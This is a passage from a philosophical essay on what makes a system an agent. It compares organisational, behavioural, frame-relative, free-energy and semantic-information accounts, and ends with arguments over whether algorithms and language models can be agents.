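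John Mingers, whom Tomczyk discusses, doubts that groups produce their own components, as autopoietic systems do. A company doesn't produce its employees, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. For example, an order leads to an invoice, which leads to a payment. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't adequately explain how these communications arise from the people who make them. Tomczyk grants that problems about self-production and boundaries remain unsolved, and that groups meet the conditions for agency only because they have living members.

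Mingers's objection has much less force against an ant colony, because a colony produces its members in a way that a company does not. The queen lays the eggs, and workers rear the young that become the next workers.

### Forests and markets

A complex adaptive system has organic unity only if its members owe their existence and form to one another and to the whole. A sterile worker ant would make little sense as a solitary animal, just as a heart would make little sense without a body.

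A market has little organic unity, although its traders adapt to one another and the resulting prices reflect more information than any one trader has. It even helps to maintain itself if trading fees pay for the exchange. But it doesn't produce its traders, and most of them could make a living in some other way. The market itself also has no obvious standard by which it succeeds or fails. A fall in the price of wheat is bad for farmers and good for bakers, and economists who call the market inefficient are applying a standard of their own.

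Ecosystems are harder to classify. In a forest, trees provide shelter and food for animals, and fungi break down dead wood, releasing nutrients that feed new trees. Mossio and Bich allow that closure of constraints might occur in ecosystems, so a forest may have a good deal of organic unity. But it lacks unity of purpose. Speed evolved in hares because it helps them escape from foxes, and in foxes because it helps them catch hares, not because it helps the forest. In an animal, by contrast, the parts maintain one another and mostly work towards the same end, probably because selection among animals has suppressed most of the competition among their cells.

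A forest may also lack adaptivity. It may recover after a fire because each species spreads wherever it can survive, without anything detecting that the forest as a whole is in danger. A forest could therefore be a self-maintaining whole without being an agent.

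## Can agency be defined by behaviour alone?

The organisational account is hard to apply. To find out whether a forest or an unfamiliar cell is an agent, we would have to know which of its parts maintain which others, and nobody has worked this out completely for any organism. Yet a small child watching a cat stalk a bird can tell that the cat is trying to catch it. Several definitions of agency therefore rely on what a system does, or would do, and ignore how it maintains itself.

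### Three ways to make a prediction

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three strategies for predicting what something will do. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we would calculate it from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we would assume that the computer works as its makers intended and follow its program step by step. From the *intentional stance*, we would treat the computer as a rational player. We would work out what it ought to want and to believe about the position, and expect the move that best serves those aims. Someone playing against the computer has time only for the third strategy.

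Dennett denies that beliefs and desires ascribed in this way are mere fictions. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, invisible from the physical stance, if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

The intentional stance is no help with a falling stone. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, if we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more simply. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. We can describe it about equally simply with a rule, "if it is too cold, start heating", or with a goal, "keep the room close to the chosen temperature".

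### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that maps what a system receives to what it does. An *agent* hypothesis gives the system a goal and predicts that it will usually take the best available step towards it. Let M<sub>d</sub> be the probability that the device hypotheses, taken together, give to the actions we observed, and M<sub>g</sub> the probability that the agent hypotheses give to them. If we start out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

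P(agent | actions) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the table, each score is −ln P, where P is the probability of the whole path under the hypotheses. A lower score is better, and a lead of *d* points means odds of e<sup>d</sup> to 1.

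| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
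| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypotheses by more than 900 to 1. The triangle that seems to change its goal counts as an agent only if the agent hypotheses allow goals to change. Otherwise, their score is 92.1, and the result favours the device hypotheses.

The results depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. The triangle that turned at walls might have counted as an agent if "stay close to a wall" had been among the goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge. A swimming bacterium would probably be a borderline case, like the thermostat, because the rule "tumble less when conditions improve" is about as short as the goal "get to where the food is".

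A more serious problem is that the experimenters chose the triangle's paths. The method rated the triangle as almost certainly an agent when they steered it to a balloon. One could reply that the agent was the triangle together with the person steering it, but the method can't be used to establish this, because someone has to identify the system before applying it. The organisational account handles puppets like this much better, since nothing about the triangle depends on where it goes. But the behavioural method can produce an answer from a recording of a few dozen steps.

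### What if actions had different effects?

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a definition based only on what a system actually does may mistake such a rock for an agent. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on the available information) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

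Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way three times in four. Heading left now gives the better chance of 0.70. If the mouse has enough trials to learn this and starts heading left, its policy depends on what its actions do, so it is an agent.

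A further experiment shows what the mouse wants. We can make the cheese appear equally often wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. They prove that its labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best policy available to them.

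The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making it colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing after training.

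They don't discuss bacteria, but we can apply the test to *E. coli*. If an experimenter added food whenever the cell tumbled, tumbling would become the best way to get fed, but the cell would still tumble less when the concentration of food rose. *E. coli* is also attracted to chemicals it can't metabolise, which suggests that its rule doesn't depend on whether following it brings food. But over many generations, natural selection might favour cells that tumble more. Like the thermostat, *E. coli* would then be an agent only together with the process that shaped it.

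*Azospirillum brasilense* loses its attraction to a chemical it can no longer metabolise, but whether it passes depends on how its policy is defined. If the policy links outside chemicals to swimming, the policy has changed and the bacterium passes. If the policy links the state of its metabolism to swimming, only the input has changed and the bacterium fails. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a model includes. If a model leaves out a goal but includes its immediate causes, for example, the algorithm labels those causes as goals.

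Kenton and colleagues' definition has a clear advantage over the organisational one, because it specifies which experiments would show what a system is trying to achieve. It also covers goals that have nothing to do with survival. But it doesn't explain why one system should count as a single agent. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake and hope to fix.

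*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement that also ignores survival. An agent must be able to transform the information it receives irreversibly, and the transformation must be able to change over time. A thermostat meets the first part, since "on" doesn't reveal the exact temperature, but its rule for switching is fixed. *E. coli* is a better candidate, because slow chemical changes in its receptors continually adjust how it responds. The condition is meant to be necessary but may not be sufficient.

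### Relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict on agency depends on choices like these. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four, and argue that each one requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle:

- *Individuality* depends on where we draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
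- *Being the source of one's actions* depends on which causal variables we include. This is the point that Kenton and colleagues conceded.
- *Having a goal* depends on which goals we count as meaningful. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that makes all outcomes equally good is consistent with any behaviour at all.
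- *Adaptivity* depends on which changes count. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if we look at how its output varies with its input, but fixed if we look at the rule.

A set of four such commitments is a *reference frame*, and Abel and colleagues conclude that nothing is an agent except relative to one.

The argument about goals shows that behaviour alone can't determine what a system is trying to do, but it is weaker against the organisational account, which doesn't infer norms from behaviour. A bacterium without food will die whatever goal we ascribe to it. The argument about boundaries is stronger, because a beaver's pond could count as part of the beaver under the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues.

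Even so, the possible frames may not all be equally good. Speed is also relative to a frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames to future work.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes the more radical claim that agency is a way of describing events that leaves out some of their physical links. Physicists may say that an agent compresses a gas by pushing a piston, but wind that drives a mass of air down a mountainside compresses it too. On this view, the "agent" is whatever system has causes that are left out of the description. This is a reasonable account of how physicists use the word, but it doesn't help us distinguish a bacterium from the wind.

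### Agency as something people ascribe

Some social scientists also locate agency outside the individual, but in social life rather than in a scientist's model. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, as they interact. They draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who ask how people distinguish agents from non-agents and when they begin to treat an AI system as an agent that can answer for what it does. Anicker's group calls this process *social licensing*.

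English treats the boy the same way in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Some languages, including Samoan, can mark the two differently, and anthropologists can use such markers to study whom speakers regard as an agent, and in what situations. People who share a language can also disagree about what counts as an agent. In an experiment by Anicker and a colleague, some participants regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

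Timaite and Castelle think that if the public comes to see AI systems as agents, the companies that make them may find it easier to shift blame onto the systems. This is a good reason to study who ascribes agency and who benefits, but it doesn't show that agency is only an ascription. Bacteria were swimming towards food for billions of years before anyone existed to ascribe agency to them. The view also leads to a regress, because the people who ascribe agency would need others to ascribe it to them. Barandiaran and colleagues found the same regress in the idea of individuals that exist only for an observer.

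The social account is more convincing for responsibility. Whether a company is responsible for what its employees do depends on laws and customs, so studying how the company maintains itself could not settle the question.

### Blankets and free energy

Two other approaches bring persistence back into the definition, but express it in mathematics that applies to any physical system, whatever its parts. The better known is the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to model the brain and the behaviour of living things. We can explain it in four steps, using a bacterium as an example.

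1. **Draw a boundary.** We divide all the relevant states into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. The blanket has two parts. *Sensory* states, such as the state of the receptors, carry the influence of the outside world inwards. *Active* states, such as the rotation of the motor, carry the cell's influence outwards. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

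   p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

2. **Define surprise.** A system that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. The *surprise* of a sensory state *s* is −ln p(s), the same kind of score that Orseau and colleagues used. If a cell senses food 80% of the time, sensing food has a surprise of 0.22 and not sensing it has a surprise of 1.61. To last, the cell must on average keep its surprise low.

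3. **Replace surprise with free energy.** The cell can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean considering everything outside that might have caused what it senses. But suppose its internal states represent a guess about the causes. *Free energy* is the surprise plus a penalty for how far the guess is from the best possible one. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

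4. **Reduce free energy.** The cell can do this by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that it senses what it expects, as when it swims towards food.

According to the principle, anything with a Markov blanket that persists in this way will behave *as if* it were guessing the causes of its sensations and acting to make its expectations come true. The blanket is a statistical boundary and need not be a physical one. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes nested blankets, with one around each cell, a larger one around the organism and perhaps another around a colony. The principle therefore describes cells, animals and ant colonies in the same terms, which is hard to do with the organisational account.

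Some critics think Markov blankets exclude too much. Flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving edges, so a fixed division into inside and outside doesn't suit them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that this is a problem only for static blankets, and lets the blanket move. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, provided that the separation between inside and outside can be approximate.

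These replies strengthen the opposite objection, that blankets include too much. If nearly every large system has one, having one can't be what makes something an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that pendulums, power grids and candles may fit the same kind of statistical description as organisms. They keep blankets as modelling tools but think we must first find out whether a system regenerates its own organisation and whether its norms are tied to its continued existence.

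Norms are also a problem for the principle. A system in effect "expects" whatever states it tends to be in. Someone with a chronic illness may be in pain most of the time, but that does not make the pain a success. A defender can base the expectations on healthy members of the species, but then the standard comes from a comparison the modeller has chosen.

In *What Drives the Brain?*, Maël Montévil and Marie Chollat-Namy (2025) criticise the free energy principle for treating the cognition of organisms as an optimisation algorithm, much like machine learning. Such an algorithm needs a quantity to minimise and a set of possible states to search. This suits a cell that keeps its acidity steady, but it suits a tadpole less well, because a tadpole's usual states differ from those of the frog it will become. A modeller could write new expectations for each stage of the animal's life, but would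 have to get them from biology, not from the principle.

### Information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make survival more central. Much of the information that two things share, in Krakauer and colleagues' statistical sense, makes no difference to either of them. *Semantic information* is the part of this shared information that a system needs to continue existing.

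They find it with a scrambling test. They choose a system, an environment and a length of time, then break the correlations between the system and its surroundings while leaving everything else alone. If the system survives just as well, the information in those correlations didn't matter for its survival.

If we move rocks from one field to another, they are about as likely to have crumbled a year later as if we had left them alone. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean will still be blowing an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to a different forest, they will be more likely to starve, because the hiding places they remember are in the old forest. The birds therefore have valuable information about their surroundings, while the rocks and hurricanes have very little.

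A small model shows how to measure the amount of information. Five locations lie in a row, and food is equally likely to be at any of them. A forager starts at location 3, knows where the food is and walks towards it. It can eat food at its own location or the next one. Knowing which of the five locations holds the food takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits.

If we scramble all this information, the forager walks towards a random location. It still eats at once if the food is at 2, 3 or 4. If the food is at either end, the forager gets close enough only two times in five, so it misses its meal in 24% of cases overall. But we can scramble part of the information without making the forager miss any meals. It can reach food at 2, 3 or 4 from where it stands, so it needs to know only whether the food is to the far left, near the middle or to the far right, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5.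 That takes 1.37 bits, so about 59% of the forager's information is semantic.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the test to a forager that moves around a square, burning fuel and steering towards food it detects. They scrambled its information by adding random errors to its sensor's direction readings, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's average lifetime hardly changed until the noise passed a threshold, then fell sharply. Small errors presumably did little harm because the forager still passed close enough to the food to collect it.

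Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. This gives plausible answers for several of our test cases. A thermostat has information about the temperature but would last just as well without it. A candle flame, like a hurricane, has little semantic information, since it burns equally well if we move it to similar air in another room. A bacterium that finds food by sensing a gradient does need its information to survive. The measure thus separates the flame from the bacterium more clearly than closure of constraints did, and we can apply it without drawing a diagram of the cell.

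The measure also allows for error. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled its information, so the information has negative value. But a male *Antechinus* would also live longer if he couldn't find females, so his mating counts as a malfunction under this measure, as it does under an account based on the individual's self-maintenance.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it by how far the system stays in a low-entropy state, meaning a narrow range of the states it could be in. They concede that this doesn't guarantee that the system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They also say that the scientist chooses the measure. Sowinski and colleagues use the forager's expected lifetime instead, but their forager dies at zero fuel only because it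 is programmed to, just as the reservoirs of Holland's agents are chosen by the modeller. The organisational account is more demanding because it requires the system's activity to produce the parts that carry it out.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also propose a way to choose the boundary, which would partly answer Abel and colleagues. We could try many divisions of the world into system and environment and keep those with the most semantic information. This might put the beaver's pond outside the beaver, as most people would. The beaver needs information about leaks in its dam, and that information would become internal if the pond were part of the beaver. But a brain also needs a great deal of information about the rest of the body to survive, so the same procedure might pick out the brain as the agent and treat the heart and lungs as its environment.

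## Why do some hold that no algorithm can be an agent?

A bacterium and a program that respond to changes in the same way get the same result on a behavioural test. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that no such test could show that a program acts, because a program is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent. He defines an *algorithm* as a sequence of precisely defined logical or mathematical operations that carries out a computation. The operations may go on forever, several may run at once, and which comes next may depend on chance. Language models and the programs that run them in a loop both fit this definition.

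We can set out the argument that Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has intrinsic goals, and only a system that makes and maintains itself has any. Organisms do this, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from people.
2. An organism's "software" and "hardware" produce each other. Computer engineers keep the two apart, so an algorithm affects the physical world only through devices that people supply.
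3. An organism lives in a *large world*, where most problems are ill-defined, and it has to find out for itself what matters. An algorithm exists in a *small world*, where every problem is well-defined.
4. So no algorithm that runs on a computer of the present kind is an agent.

Jaeger also predicts that such algorithms will almost certainly never reach general intelligence. That prediction further assumes that general intelligence requires agency, so it could be wrong even if the argument about agency is right.

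### Who sets the goals?

Jaeger points out that the Encyclopaedia Britannica defines a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization". Even a language model that learns from unlabelled text is doing a task that people chose for it, continuing phrases, whereas a bacterium keeps itself alive without anyone having given it that task.

But the bacterium didn't choose its goals either. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, say that bacteria can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations. If a bacterium's goal can be its own even though natural selection put it there, we can't conclude that a program's goal isn't its own just because training put it there.

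Jaeger's better reason is that a bacterium must keep doing work to stay in existence, while an algorithm cannot spend energy to persist. People can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting its performance. On this version of the premise, a goal is intrinsic if the system's existence depends on pursuing it, regardless of the goal's history.

This compares a living body with an abstraction, though. An algorithm, like a recipe, spends no energy itself. The fair comparison is between a bacterium and a computer running the algorithm. Computers also use power, heat up and wear out, but they differ from bacteria in that their programs do very little to keep them running. Technicians replace the failed disks. A company may be more willing to pay those technicians if the program works well, but then the program, like the kitten whose mother keeps it warm, benefits from upkeep that others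 carry out.

Programs depend on people for power and spare parts because of how people build and run computers, and this could change if a program controlled the machinery that supplied them. Because of this possibility, *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) recommends engineering standards that stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and global energy audits to detect emerging agency.

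*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein's (2025) reply to Hossaini, adds a reason that Jaeger's three premises don't include. Flames appear spontaneously, but an organism always comes from an earlier organism, and Soto and Sonnenschein count this history among the features that set living things apart. They think only cells have minimal agency. An ecosystem contains agents but isn't one, and a virus needs a host cell to do anything.

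The first cells, however, cannot have come from earlier cells. If descent from an organism were necessary for agency, those cells would not have been agents, however closely they resembled their offspring. Descent explains how today's organisms got their organisation, but it seems a poor requirement for agency.

Soto and Sonnenschein also ask who would judge whether an AI's actions had succeeded, the AI or its creator. A bacterium needs no judge because it either lives or dies. The only obvious standard for a program that books flights is whether the customer got the right ticket.

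### Hardware that the software builds

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. The table can be written on the tape too, so a single machine can carry out any algorithm. Modern computers approximate this design with a finite memory, which is why a computer can run many programs and the same program can run on different computers.

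Biologists often compare DNA to the tape of a Turing machine and the enzymes that read it to the machine's reading head. Jaeger thinks the comparison fails for two reasons. First, a cell builds these enzymes from instructions in the DNA. Second, a new protein has to fold into shape before it can work. The DNA doesn't encode this folding, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell, and the proteins themselves help maintain those conditions. We can therefore describe the cell's software and hardware separately, but we can't physically separate them.

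Soto and Sonnenschein go further. A hammer can be made of any material that lets it drive nails, but they hold that the functions of organisms are inseparable from particular materials such as DNA, proteins and membranes, and they suspect the same is true of agency. Every undisputed agent is made of these materials, but that is weak evidence about what other materials could do, because nobody has built a self-producing system out of anything else to compare. The definition of agency they borrow from Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't mention materials.

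Jaeger cares about the separation because a program needs sensors, motors and translation rules from outside, whereas a cell makes its own. But when someone picks up a glass with a prosthetic hand, that is an action, even though engineers made the hand and its controls. Jaeger could answer that the rest of the person is self-made. That seems right, but then the requirement is self-production, which is already in the first premise. A robot that manufactured all its own parts would meet that requirement even if someone could copy its program to another machine. The second premise is better read as an explanation of why present computers don't make themselves than as a separate obstacle to agency.

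### Is a simulated cell a cell?

Programmers can imitate self-production without building anything physical. Jaeger accepts that patterns on a grid can produce themselves, and that lambda-calculus, a formal language in which functions can operate on other functions, can represent the circular organisation of a cell. Would such a simulation be an agent?

Whether an algorithm can be an agent depends on whether agency is more like digestion or addition. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated calculator really does add. If being an agent means using energy to rebuild a body, agency is like digestion, and simulating it does not produce an agent. In Varela, Maturana and Uribe's 1974 simulation, a membrane repairs its gaps, but the computer would use much the same power if the membrane fell apart. If agency depends only on organisation, it is more like addition, and an algorithm could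 have it. Varela, Maturana and Uribe seem to have leaned towards this view, since they required a network to be a distinct unit in the space where its components exist, and they treated a grid as such a space. Barandiaran's later emphasis on physical work favours the comparison with digestion.

Robert Rosen made the stronger claim that no simulation can completely capture an organism's organisation. In Rosen's model of a cell, metabolism and repair renew each other in a loop, so each function exists only because the others do. Jaeger and colleagues call such functions *collectively impredicative*, meaning they define and generate one another. One consequence is that none of the functions can begin until all of them are present, which Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who has extended Rosen's model, calls the *starting problem*.

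Rosen argued that no algorithm can fully capture a system with loops of this kind. Jaeger and colleagues compare this limit to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. A computer could imitate much of what a cell does, but not everything the cell might do or evolve into. If Rosen was right, organisms disprove the conjecture that every physical process is computable.

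Something circular can still be computable. The equation *x* = cos *x* defines a number in terms of itself, yet anyone can find that number by entering 1 on a calculator set to radians and pressing the cosine key until the display settles at about 0.739. Jaeger cites a 2009 paper by Mossio and colleagues among the work that models closure in lambda-calculus, which is a problem for Rosen's argument if closure was supposed to be the uncomputable part. The starting problem isn't decisive either, because a programmer can begin a simulation with every part in place, just as a new bacterium inherits working parts from its parent.

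Defenders of Rosen reply that a real organism can always do something the modeller left out. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview, Jaeger applies this to a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced, one at a time, by artificial devices. He argues that what a neuron contributes depends on its history and surroundings, so nobody could list all its contributions and be sure that a device reproduced them. He allows that it is an empirical question when, if ever, the replacements would fail.

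But Jaeger also says in the interview that no model is perfect, and that even the laws of physics are only very good maps. If every model is incomplete, a model of a hurricane is too, so incompleteness can't be what sets organisms apart. A proof that nobody can fully simulate a cell would show only that an algorithm can't be a perfect copy of one. It would leave open whether an algorithm could be an agent of some other kind.

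### Finding out what matters

Chess is a small world because, although the number of possible games is astronomical, the rules determine which moves are legal in every position. An animal in a forest has no fixed list of possible moves. The signals it gets are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and which of them matter depends partly on the animal. For example, a paramecium, a single-celled swimmer, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while the water's viscosity barely affects a porpoise, whose body is shaped to glide.

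Jaeger and colleagues call the process of picking out what matters *relevance realisation*. They argue that it cannot be entirely algorithmic:

1. To solve a problem by computation, a system needs a starting state, a goal and a defined set of possible steps.
2. The large world doesn't supply these, so the system must first pick out the relevant features of its situation.
3. Relevant features have no property in common across all situations, and nobody can list them in advance, so no general rule identifies them.
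4. If we treat finding them as a further computational problem, that problem needs its own starting state, goal and steps, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do find what is relevant, so they must do it by something other than computation.

Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but they don't end the regress, because the system still has to recognise which rule suits the situation.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms avoid the regress because their goals, their available actions and their *affordances* (the opportunities and obstacles around them) continually reshape one another. For example, a bacterium might find sugar and a toxin in the same place. Whichever way it swims, it changes what it can reach next, and perhaps which need is most urgent. Over generations, natural selection preserves the responses that work.

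For *E. coli*, though, the regress ends with a set of receptors that respond to some chemicals and ignore others. Jaeger and colleagues agree that bacterial swimming is an evolved habit with very little flexibility. The receptors are a frame fixed in advance, and such a frame is supposed to confine an algorithm to a small world. If the bacterium still realises relevance, it is hard to see why a program with the same fixed rule doesn't.

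Those who hold this view answer that nothing can be relevant to a system that has nothing to gain or lose. That is a reasonable use of the word "relevant", but the argument then depends on its first premise again and no longer uses the regress.

Step 5 also sets too high a standard for algorithms. Perhaps no algorithm picks out the relevant features in every possible situation, but no organism does so either, as when moths circle lamps. Jaeger and colleagues say that an organism's choices need only be good enough, and a finite procedure whose choices are usually good enough could explain that much success.

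### Cracking coconuts with an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply similar reasoning to inventiveness in an earlier paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They point out that a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders, or crack coconuts with its corners. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, and we can't deduce one from another. For example, we can't deduce that an engine block can crack coconuts from the fact that it makes a good paperweight.

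Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms can't improvise. A program, they say, works by deduction from an *ontology*, the set of objects, properties and relations that its programmers defined. It can recombine these but cannot go beyond them, much as a child with only Lego bricks can build endless things, but only by clicking studs together. People can go beyond the set they are given, as the child would by bringing in sticky tape and a knife.

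They concede that a program could discover that an engine block can be used to crack coconuts if it had three pieces of information: engine blocks have hard corners, hitting breakable things against hard corners breaks them, and coconuts are breakable. Nobody has to write these down for a language model, because its training text is full of facts about corners, coconuts and most other things. The lack of a complete list doesn't put anything beyond an algorithm either. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, but a short set of grammatical rules can generate endlessly many new ones.

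Roli and colleagues would call such sentences mere recombination. But a program that represents a brick's shape and hardness as well as its studs can also represent cutting it. The program is still limited by the properties it represents, and a human brain presumably has similar limits. To show that people escape them, we would need an example of someone finding a use that wasn't a new combination of properties they could already detect, and neither the screwdriver nor the engine block is such an example.

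Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, or at least their probabilities, so nothing it does comes from the history of its own organisation. A forum reply, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that this "historicity" is just memory, which language models have in the numbers they learned in training and in the text they are currently processing. The reply is right that a model's past affects what it does. But Roli and colleagues mean an organisation that keeps itself going by producing its own next state, and a language model has no such organisation.

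### Making use of chance

Raymond and Denis Noble (2025), who also respond to Hossaini, argue in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* that the difference lies instead in how agents harness chance. When an unfamiliar microbe invades the body, immune cells greatly increase the mutation rate in the small stretch of DNA that shapes their antibodies. This produces many random variants, and the body uses those that fit the invader well enough. The Nobles speculate that choices work similarly. Random activity in the nervous system produces options, and the organism compares them with the problem it faces, so a choice can be both unpredictable and reasonable.

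The Nobles don't think adding random numbers to a program would make it an agent. Organisms harness chance at every level, from the channels in a nerve cell's membrane to social life, whereas people put the randomness into a program. The Nobles think it may be difficult, though not impossible, to build a machine that reproduces the whole process.

Holland's genetic algorithm already does something like what the immune system does, since it varies rules at random and keeps the ones that work. Holland put the randomness there, just as natural selection put the mutation mechanism into immune cells. Many programs use a formula to produce numbers that look random, and will repeat exactly the same behaviour if restarted with the same settings. Replacing the formula with a source of electrical noise would make such a program unpredictable. If agency required real chance, this change could turn a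 mere tool into an agent, which is hard to believe.

### Language models and the three conditions

The arguments so far are about algorithms in general. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) ask more narrowly whether present language models meet the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Not met | People produce and maintain the model, and its own activity does neither |
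| Normativity | Not met | Its standards come from training, and nothing threatens it if it fails |
| Interactional asymmetry | Partly met | It responds to prompts, but its output can steer what it does next |

On individuality, those who hold this view find it hard even to say what the system is. It might be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. None of these produces or sustains itself.

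On normativity, they describe the model's output as *purpose-structured*, because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and *purpose-bounded*, because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. In their terms, a machine performs operations, an agent performs actions, and a "task" is something either can carry out. A model can therefore complete a task, such as booking a flight, without caring about the result.

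They also point out that a model often doesn't identify its mistakes until someone asks it to check, although it usually can when asked. This is weaker evidence, because developers can build the checking into the model or the surrounding program, as Barandiaran and Almendros note when they describe models trained to reason step by step. A model that checks its own work still has nothing at stake in the result, which is the more important part of their case.

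Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on the third condition. By itself, a language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it retains nothing afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Developers strengthen this effect by adding a longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to something rolling downhill, and say that a model with these additions can partly reshape the landscape it rolls through.

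A software agent that runs for hours and writes files that determine what it reads later seems to meet this condition. It modulates its interaction with its surroundings at least as clearly as *E. coli* does by changing how often it tumbles. But the 2009 definition requires the modulation to help maintain the system that does it, and the software agent's modulation does not.

These arguments do not rule out every possible algorithm. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can be an autonomous individual with its own norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues did in 2009. If such a network could develop in a simulated robot, as Egbert has argued, then some other program could be an agent even if today's language models are not. Jaeger, however, holds that nothing running on a conventional computer can be an agent.

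### Forecasts about what algorithms can do

Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. He thinks we can properly formalise only reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. From this he infers that algorithms won't surpass people in general intelligence, and he calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth". In the July 2026 interview, he says that language models have been plateauing and that there has been no progress on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of getting a program to identify what is relevant.

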